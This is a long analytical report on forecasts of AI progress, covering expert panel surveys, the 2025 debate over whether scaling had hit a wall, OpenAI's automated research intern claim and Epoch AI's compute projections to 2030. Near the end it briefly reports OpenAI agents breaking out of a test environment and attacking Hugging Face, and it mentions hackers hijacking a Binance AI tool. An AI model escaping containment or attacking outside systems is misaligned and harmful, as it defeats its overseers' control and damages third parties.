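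The first version of the report presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is something else. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would then vote for "rapid", and *b* the share that would vote for it anyway. The expected share is

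*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose, adapting one of titotal's examples, that *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should then predict that 36% of the panel will vote for it. By the same formula, a forecaster who answered 23% thinks rapid progress has only a 4% chance. If the panel makes fewer mistakes, so that *b* is 10%, the same answer implies a 16% chance. The forecaster's answer is guaranteed to match their own probability of rapid progress only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

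Many panelists probably did not do this calculation. One superforecaster said he misread the question, and the institute described it in three different ways in its own report. The 23% therefore likely mixes vote shares and ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected the wording but defended the design, arguing that a question it can score gives people a reason to think hard and shows later who forecast well. titotal suggests also asking for the ordinary probability, which would take little effort and would have avoided the problem.

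A later survey supports the view that the 23% is too high. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Together these imply a roughly 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario is in most respects more demanding, since it also requires robots that can fix plumbing, yet it was given a 23% chance for 2030.

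### What the panel expects

Members of the public gave rapid progress a 26% chance, slightly higher than the experts did. On most other questions, they expected less progress than the experts. For example, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, while the median expert expected 75%. Superforecasters gave statistically similar answers to the experts in 69% of forecasts and expected less progress in most of the others.

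Experts who leaned towards rapid progress cited growing time horizons and the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Those who leaned towards slow progress cited energy, the cost of compute and a shortage of good data, or thought even moderate progress would need a new kind of model. Some held their views strongly, and one called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

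Murphy and colleagues contrast the panel with the heads of AI companies, who they say predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. This fits Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. It fits Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind less well, since in August 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2030 at the earliest.

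The clearest evidence of how views changed in 2026 comes from the institute's question about AI's likely impact by 2040, which panelists rate on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average hardly changed. These averages compare the same people's answers at both dates, so changes in panel membership can't explain the increases. This ability to track the same people is the main advantage of a standing panel over one-off surveys, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, are also prone to framing effects and selection bias.

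Sarma and colleagues also raise the old worry that people have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The panel's median date, if AGI arrives this century, is 2050, which was 24 years away at the time.

### The track record

The institute ran an earlier forecasting tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, and that by mid-2025 their forecasts could be scored on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights three benchmarks, two testing general knowledge and reading and one testing mathematics, on which models scored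 well above the forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

The current panel has already underestimated AI at least once. In 2025 its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The panel's error is in the same direction as those of 2022, though one miss doesn't prove bad judgement.

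The panel's forecasts of time horizons also look low. In spring 2026 the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours around 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the panel in effect forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to nearly three years. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, or they may have treated eight hours as a distant milestone without working out how few doublings away it was.

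In the panel's defence, superforecasters earned their title through years of accurate predictions on other subjects, and few other sources of AI forecasts have any track record. After 2022, though, it is doubtful how far that skill carries over to AI. Among members of the public whom the institute had scored before, accuracy was only weakly related to forecasts about AI, and whether the more accurate forecasters expected faster or slower progress varied by question. The panel's past errors are a reason to shift its forecasts towards faster progress, but they don't show by how much.

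### Three bundles for many possible worlds

Yarrow Bouchard objected to the scenarios themselves in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Respondents had to choose among three scenarios, and Bouchard considers even the slow one very optimistic, partly because it includes household robots. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The institute's question asks for the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, including a stall. A reader who sees "28% slow" therefore cannot tell how much of that 28% is for a stall.

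Since then, the larger difficulty has been AI's uneven progress. An AI system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not fit the slow scenario, where AI rarely solves hard problems. On METR's software tasks, models passed the slow scenario's eight-hour mark early in 2026. Yet even the moderate scenario requires robots that can work in any American home and self-driving taxis that can go anywhere. If AI advances much faster in software and mathematics than in robotics, panelists in 2030 will have to decide how much weight to give each, and their vote will partly reflect that choice.

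The vote also doesn't distinguish a slowdown caused by technical limits from a deliberate one. The distinction matters because the panel's median expert, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Experts in the same survey also predicted what would follow if progress were slow or rapid. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The median probability of a catastrophe this century in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. These estimates depend less on how likely each scenario is, so policymakers can combine them with their own odds.

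### appliedAI's three projections

The appliedAI Institute, a German institute that advises European decision-makers, gives much higher odds of acceleration. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), last updated in August, covers the next 36 months. It assigns a 5% chance to a plateau with only marginal improvement, 50% to progress at the recent pace, and 45% to an accelerated pace in which gains compound and AI contributes meaningfully to AI research.

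The 5% is not directly comparable with the panel's 28%. The appliedAI Institute started from the much better models of 2026, and its projections differ in the speed of progress, whereas the panel's scenarios describe a level of capability in 2030. The institute's projections also don't include an ordinary slowdown. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and began to double every eight, they would grow about 23-fold in three years. That is far more than marginal growth, but far less than the 512-fold growth of the earlier trend.

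The odds are the institute's own judgement, and it has announced no test for scoring them. It uses AI-based tools for part of the monitoring, including finding news and interpreting signals, and human experts review the results. The institute warns that the tools may miss or misread developments. It illustrates expert views of the timeline with dates from Amodei, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, all of whom run or have run companies that develop AI.

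The paper sorts policies by how likely they are to be needed. It treats retraining workers as worthwhile on any projection, but emergency measures to replace lost income tax as worthwhile only if progress accelerates, so it labels those measures with the probability of acceleration, 45%.

### Newman's early signs

Policymakers will have to wait years to learn which forecasts for 2030 are right. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman asked what would show this sooner. He described a slow scenario and a fast one, without giving odds. In the slow scenario, AI improves mainly at self-contained problems with clear answers, agents keep disappointing past 2030, and by 2035 AI matters about as much as the smartphone. In the fast scenario, AI-generated training data and AI-assisted research drive rapid progress,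 though Newman doubted that even this would bring AGI before the end of 2028.

If the fast world was the real one, Newman expected many of the following signs in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026.

- *Reasoning keeps improving and spreads beyond mathematics and code.* The first half has clearly happened. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many disciplines, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74%, with tools, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is some evidence for the second half too, since in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters.
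- *People use agents for long, open-ended tasks.* This has happened in software. One engineer, backed by a team, used agents to rebuild a GitHub product as 800,000 lines of new code in under four months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). Newman also had in mind work such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files, for which the evidence is thinner.
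- *AI becomes hard to trick.* It has not become hard enough. Hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked one of its own AI tools, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).
- *Use spreads beyond early adopters.* This is partly true. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.
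- *Larger models still bring broad gains.* This probably holds. Google DeepMind credited an unusually strong model partly to extra compute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), though extra compute need not mean a larger model.
- *Spending on data centres keeps multiplying.* It has. Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to data centres, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).
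- *A major new technique appears each year, ideally one that lets models learn continuously.* This is unclear, because companies publicise what their models can do more readily than how they trained them.

Newman thought the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, might stay hidden inside the companies. Some evidence has since become public, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two scenarios. Newman expected AI to double researchers' speed even in the slow scenario. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output, but the company thinks that figure is too high, so the true increase could be not far above that doubling.

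Two of the slow world's predictions have nonetheless proved wrong. Newman expected models to struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours, but by November 2026 METR was reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours. Agents also became useful, at least to programmers, years earlier than in the slow world. Newman wrote the slow world as the slowest path that was easy to defend, barring catastrophe or a deliberate pause, so ruling it out still leaves a wide range of speeds between the two worlds.

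## OpenAI and the claim that scaling had hit a wall

Between November 2024 and August 2025, many journalists and policymakers came to believe that AI progress was hitting a wall, largely because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointed them. They had some evidence that one way of improving models had become a poor use of money, but they were wrong that progress as a whole was ending. By November 2026, METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours, roughly twelve times GPT-5's.

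### The case for a wall

The debate began with pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly gaining too little from larger pretraining runs. In November, Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". He offered no evidence, and because his company depends on investors, he would probably have denied a wall even if there were one. But a month later, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, o3 raised the best scores on some of the hardest tests of mathematics, programming and science by at least ten percentage points.

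The reports and the denial were compatible. The reports were about pretraining, whereas o3's gains came mostly from post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training done afterward. Larger pretraining runs could have stopped yielding worthwhile gains while AI as a whole kept improving.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model. It used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI engineer explaining that the company had to spread the training over several computer clusters because no single one had enough capacity. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), fifteen times the price for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT.

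Users did not think GPT-4.5 was worth the money. Hobbs and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, did not prefer it to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had also found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, later than many had expected. Altman had earlier compared it to having an adviser with a PhD in every subject. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article about the launch, described a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the New Yorker asked whether AI would get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

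Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to establish scaling there, gave the argument more authority. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with very big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. Sutskever had by then founded a company that was betting on new research ideas, so he too stood to gain from this view. He still expected that within 5 to 20 years AI would learn as well as a person does.

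### How large a step GPT-5 was

Hobbs and colleagues set GPT-5's results beside those of GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been using until the day of the launch:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students | 42% | 99.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 70% | 86% |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |

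The mathematics result probably overstates GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the competition without tools, so the 99.6% was presumably with tools, such as the ability to run code. OpenAI warns against comparing scores obtained with tools to scores obtained without them. If GPT-4o had no tools, the fair comparison is between 94.6% and 42%, which is still a very large gap.

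The science result may understate the progress, because OpenAI tested the version of GPT-4o that was in ChatGPT in August 2025, after more than a year of updates. Epoch AI had measured the August 2024 version at only 49%. Different testing methods might explain some of the difference, but the updates had probably improved the model a good deal too.

METR's estimate of task length is the least precise of the three. *tdko's Shortform* gives the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 as 8 to 65 minutes. Even 8 minutes would be four times the estimate for GPT-4o.

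The step looks much smaller next to the best models of the preceding months. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that o3 had already scored 88.9% on the same mathematics competition without tools. In independent tests, GPT-5 was about level with models from Google and xAI on science questions and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on a set of abstract puzzles. Those tests led Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, to call the model a small step for intelligence, and compared with other recent top models, he was right. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4o in o3 and other models, so GPT-5 was a big change mainly for people who had not been using them.

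Many of the critics instead said that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The New Scientist journalist named two tests when Obsolete asked for examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Neither test left room for a second jump of the same size. Counting errors instead of correct answers reverses the HumanEval result. GPT-4 cut the failure rate threefold, from 100% to 33%, and GPT-5 cut it fivefold, to 6.6%. On a harder coding test, where models still had room to improve, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 2.8% and GPT-5 scored 65%.

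Time horizons have no maximum score, so they allow a better comparison between generations. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's (about 5.2 doublings), and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's (about 4.6 doublings). The second increase was smaller, but it also took less time, so it does not indicate a slowdown.

| Step | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Average doubling time |
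|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36 times | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25 times | 6.2 months |

The difference in doubling times is far too small to show an acceleration, given the measurement error, but there is no sign of a slowdown either. GPT-5 was a somewhat smaller step because it was released after a shorter wait.

### Why users and benchmarks disagreed

Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought many users had no way to notice the improvement. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes or help with an email gains little from a model better at competition mathematics.

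Users also noticed that GPT-5 was more reserved than GPT-4o, whose warmth many people liked. The benchmarks did not measure this difference. OpenAI had trained the new model to flatter people less, and in its tests the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The company acknowledged that such a change can make users less satisfied. An LMArena vote doesn't show whether a person found an answer less useful or less friendly.

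Many users did not get the model that had earned the high scores. GPT-5 in ChatGPT had two models, one quick and one that reasoned at length, and a router chose between them for each question. OpenAI ran its benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. People who asked ordinary questions often got the quick model and could not easily tell which one had answered. OpenAI also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, and the launch had technical faults.

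The LMArena evidence was mixed. *AISN 61 OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, a newsletter from the time of the launch, reported that GPT-5 topped the site's text leaderboard, whereas Hobbs and colleagues, using rankings from September, found that users did not prefer it to GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. The two may have looked at different versions of GPT-5, or the votes may have shifted. The ten highest-ranked text models in September 2025 had all come out that year, so users generally preferred newer models, even if GPT-5 did not impress them. Businesses seem to have liked GPT-5 better than the public did. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the launch, though he was not a neutral source.

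The benchmarks deserve some suspicion too. Developers have strong incentives to train for well-known tests, and test questions can end up in the training data. Hobbs and colleagues point out that most benchmarks consist of short, clearly defined tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. A large gain on them may overstate how much a model has improved at messier work. But contamination alone seems unlikely to explain gains on so many different tests, including METR's long coding tasks.

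### What GPT-5 showed about scaling

Observers tried to infer from GPT-5's price whether OpenAI had scaled up again. Its output cost $10 per million tokens, the same as GPT-4o's, which suggested a model of similar size. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, since a company may lower its prices to win customers. OpenAI has charged $15 and $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output at different times.

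Even if the price of a token exactly matched the cost of producing it, the price would reveal little about training. That cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the hardware it runs on, and a developer can train a small model for much longer without making it more expensive to run. The price per token also isn't enough to work out the price of an answer, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies.

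Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training effective enough that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies between tasks.

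OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than the company could spare while competitors were catching up. Its spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of this went to experiments rather than the final training run.

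GPT-5 did not test whether much larger pretraining runs still worked, because OpenAI had not attempted one. A pretraining run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's was probably out of reach anyway. By You's estimate, it would take at least 200,000 specialised chips (GPUs) running for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve customers. He did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

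GPT-4.5 was a better test, and it did not clearly fail. tmychow used eight models that Meta had released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as this trend predicted for ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. A trend from one company's models is only a rough guide to another's, but the result suggests that people were disappointed because tenfold scaling had never improved scores very much, and reasoning methods now improved them more with less compute.

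Grok 4 is the best evidence that scale alone no longer guaranteed a lead. xAI pretrained it on an unusually large scale, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested to Transformer that xAI had spent money where others had found better algorithms, which may be true. On this narrower point about scale, Sutskever and the reports of late 2024 were largely right.

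### Altman's forecasts and targets

Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, two months before GPT-5, when commentators were predicting a slowdown. He opened it by declaring that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that could find novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027. He also described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, a much looser use of the term than Anthropic's. He still argued that people would experience these changes as gradual, because they would quickly get used to each advance.

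The prediction about novel insights has come true. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although the AI that helped find it was Anthropic's. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The claim that a takeoff had started is harder to assess, because Altman did not say what measurement would have shown him wrong.

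He was more specific in an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme. The dates made it possible to hold the company to account, but the term "intern-level" was very vague.

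### Whether OpenAI built its research intern

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said it was making strong progress towards the 2028 target.

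Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. The definition also seems to have become easier to meet. When Will Douglas Heaven interviewed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, the plan was for an intern that could handle tasks of a few days on its own. By September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that worked under human direction.

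Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did.

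OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, which is closer to what the definition requires. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity, and a task of a few days is several times longer than these.

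OpenAI probably met the target as it defined it in September. METR later found time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, which gives some independent support. But that figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and models complete tasks of that length only half the time. The system's need for steering does not disqualify it, since real interns also need direction. The published evidence does not show that the system met the earlier description, an autonomous intern that handles such tasks. A fairer test would have set the research tasks, a pass mark and a limit on human help in October 2025, and had outsiders judge the results.

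To meet the 2028 target, agents will have to do more of the work that people still do. Kahn describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, since deciding what to study takes fewer words than writing the code to study it. But OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as usage has, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will hold it back.

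### What one release can show

GPT-4 set expectations that later models could hardly meet. It led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, until February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leading model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by only 17% in seven weeks, but almost 18-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When companies release models this often, each one will look like a small improvement on the last even if progress is fast.

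A version number is an even worse unit of progress, because the developer chooses when to use it, and that choice can change the headlines without changing what AI can do. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would have seemed more deserving.

Progress was in fact speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dated the start of the change to April 2024, months before the first reports of a wall. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, because dating a change in a trend requires scores from many later models. For the same reason, commentators in August 2025 had no good basis for announcing a slowdown.

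*GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes how quickly people in Washington decided that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI would not get much better. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete links this new mood to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. That link is doubtful, because Nvidia had already announced in July that the government would grant the licences.

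Outsiders also can't tell from a disappointing or late release alone what caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Pachocki has since said he hopes such voluntary slowdowns will become common. If the pause had lasted for months and OpenAI had not explained it, outsiders could easily have concluded that scaling had hit a wall again.

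## Epoch AI's projection of continued scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, tries to forecast AI progress by extending trends in compute, money, power, chips and data to the end of the decade. If these trends hold, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned the report and has an interest in its conclusions, though Epoch AI takes sole responsibility for them.

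Epoch AI assumes that a trend will continue unless something obvious would stop it. Extending the trend as it stood in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. The forecast also assumes that compute is the scarcest input to AI progress, and that researchers will find the new methods they need faster than companies can build data centres. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty.

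### The inputs and their limits

| Input | Growth per year | Level in 2030 | Where it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ operations for the largest run | Wherever one of the inputs below does |
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9 times | About $200 billion | After 2028, if investors lose confidence |
| Power for the largest run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts | Possibly above a few gigawatts |
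| Installed AI chips | 2.3 times | Equivalent to 600 million H100s | Between 2027 and 2032 |
| Training text | 2.7 times | More than people have published | Before 2027, for human text alone |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times | 180 times that of 2025 | If experiments run short of compute |

The H100, an Nvidia chip, is the usual unit of AI computing power. The dates for chips and the algorithmic efficiency row come from the calculations below, and the rest of the table comes from Epoch AI.

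*Training compute* has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and five years of fourfold growth multiply it by 1,024. A run of 10²⁹ operations would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. Developers also need compute to serve customers, but Epoch AI doubts that this will crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering could get about the same results with 10 units for each, which is about a fifth of the total compute.

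Epoch AI worries about money more than any other input. The $200 billion is the price of hardware that a company can use for many models, so one model's share would be in the billions. AI companies' revenue was growing about threefold a year, fast enough to reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that doubling output on a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely would add 1–2% to GDP, so the investment could pay off even if AI fell well short of replacing workers. In 2025, companies' spending plans were consistent with the trend continuing until 2028.

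*Chips* were increasing only about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Runs could grow faster than supply because each used only about 2.5% of the world's AI chips, but at those rates the share would roughly double every year, reaching 10% in late 2027 and 40% in late 2029. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, assumed that a company could obtain between 10% and 40% of the supply for one run, so by Epoch AI's own figures chips might run short before 2030. Supply has since grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, the share would reach 10% in 2029 and 40% in 2032.

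Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than processor manufacturing, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Advanced packaging joins memory and processor into one unit.

*Data* may be the first limit on scaling, at least for text written by people. People have published between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of text, and developers could plausibly use all of it before 2027. Images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold, which would last a little over two more years if data use grew 2.7-fold a year. After that, developers would depend on text written by models. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. To train its R1 reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of worked attempts. This method works when a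 computer can check the answers. It is less clear how much models learn from their own output on other subjects, so data could still limit scaling there.

Epoch AI does not forecast *algorithmic efficiency* separately, because it regards better algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute. But Hobbs and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months. If that continued for five more years, each unit of compute would become about 180 times as effective, on top of the thousandfold growth in compute itself. Epoch AI sees some evidence that finding such improvements also takes large amounts of compute.

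### From operations to gigawatts

Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁹ operations in two months, about the length of recent training runs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run typically gets around 30% of that. In two months, or 5.3 million seconds, one chip does about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. The developer therefore needs

10²⁹ / (1.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 63 million H100s.

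The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That is 1.6 kilowatts per H100, so 63 million of them would need about 100 gigawatts.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and their energy use about threefold, so each unit of energy does about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before. Over five years, these gains compound to a factor of 7.6 and cut the requirement to 13 gigawatts, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10 gigawatts.

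The power needed depends heavily on the length of the training run. Spread over nine months, the same computation would need only 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers nine months about the longest run worth doing, since a rival that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Increases in run length account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to replace that third to keep compute growing as fast, mostly by using more chips and power.

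Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, 13 gigawatts would cost about $490 billion, more than twice the $200 billion projected for the largest cluster, though the higher figure includes buildings as well as hardware.

The world can supply this much electricity. Epoch AI expects AI to use between 1.2% and 2.4% of the world's electricity in 2030, depending on how fast demand grows. Delivering gigawatts to one place is harder, and may be impossible by 2030 for the largest training runs. Developers have begun to spread training across several sites, and they can build gas plants, or solar farms with batteries, that don't need a grid connection.

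### What could break the trend

Epoch AI considers three kinds of deviation from its projection most credible. One is a change in how society coordinates AI development, such as a loss of confidence among investors or tight regulation. Another is a shortage of chips or energy. The last is a change in how companies produce AI, especially research automation, which could make progress faster than projected.

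The first category covers both meanings of "slowdown", because governments may regulate to hold AI back, while a loss of investment forces developers to slow down. Some regulation falls between the two. For example, a town that refuses a data centre because of its water use slows AI development a little without meaning to.

Epoch AI did not build a forecast of research automation. Its projection assumes that researchers need more compute to use more ideas, but it is still disputed whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

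### Chips and data centres in late 2026

Most of the physical inputs that outsiders can measure were growing about as fast as Epoch AI projected, or faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

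The frontier companies have grown faster than the industry. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

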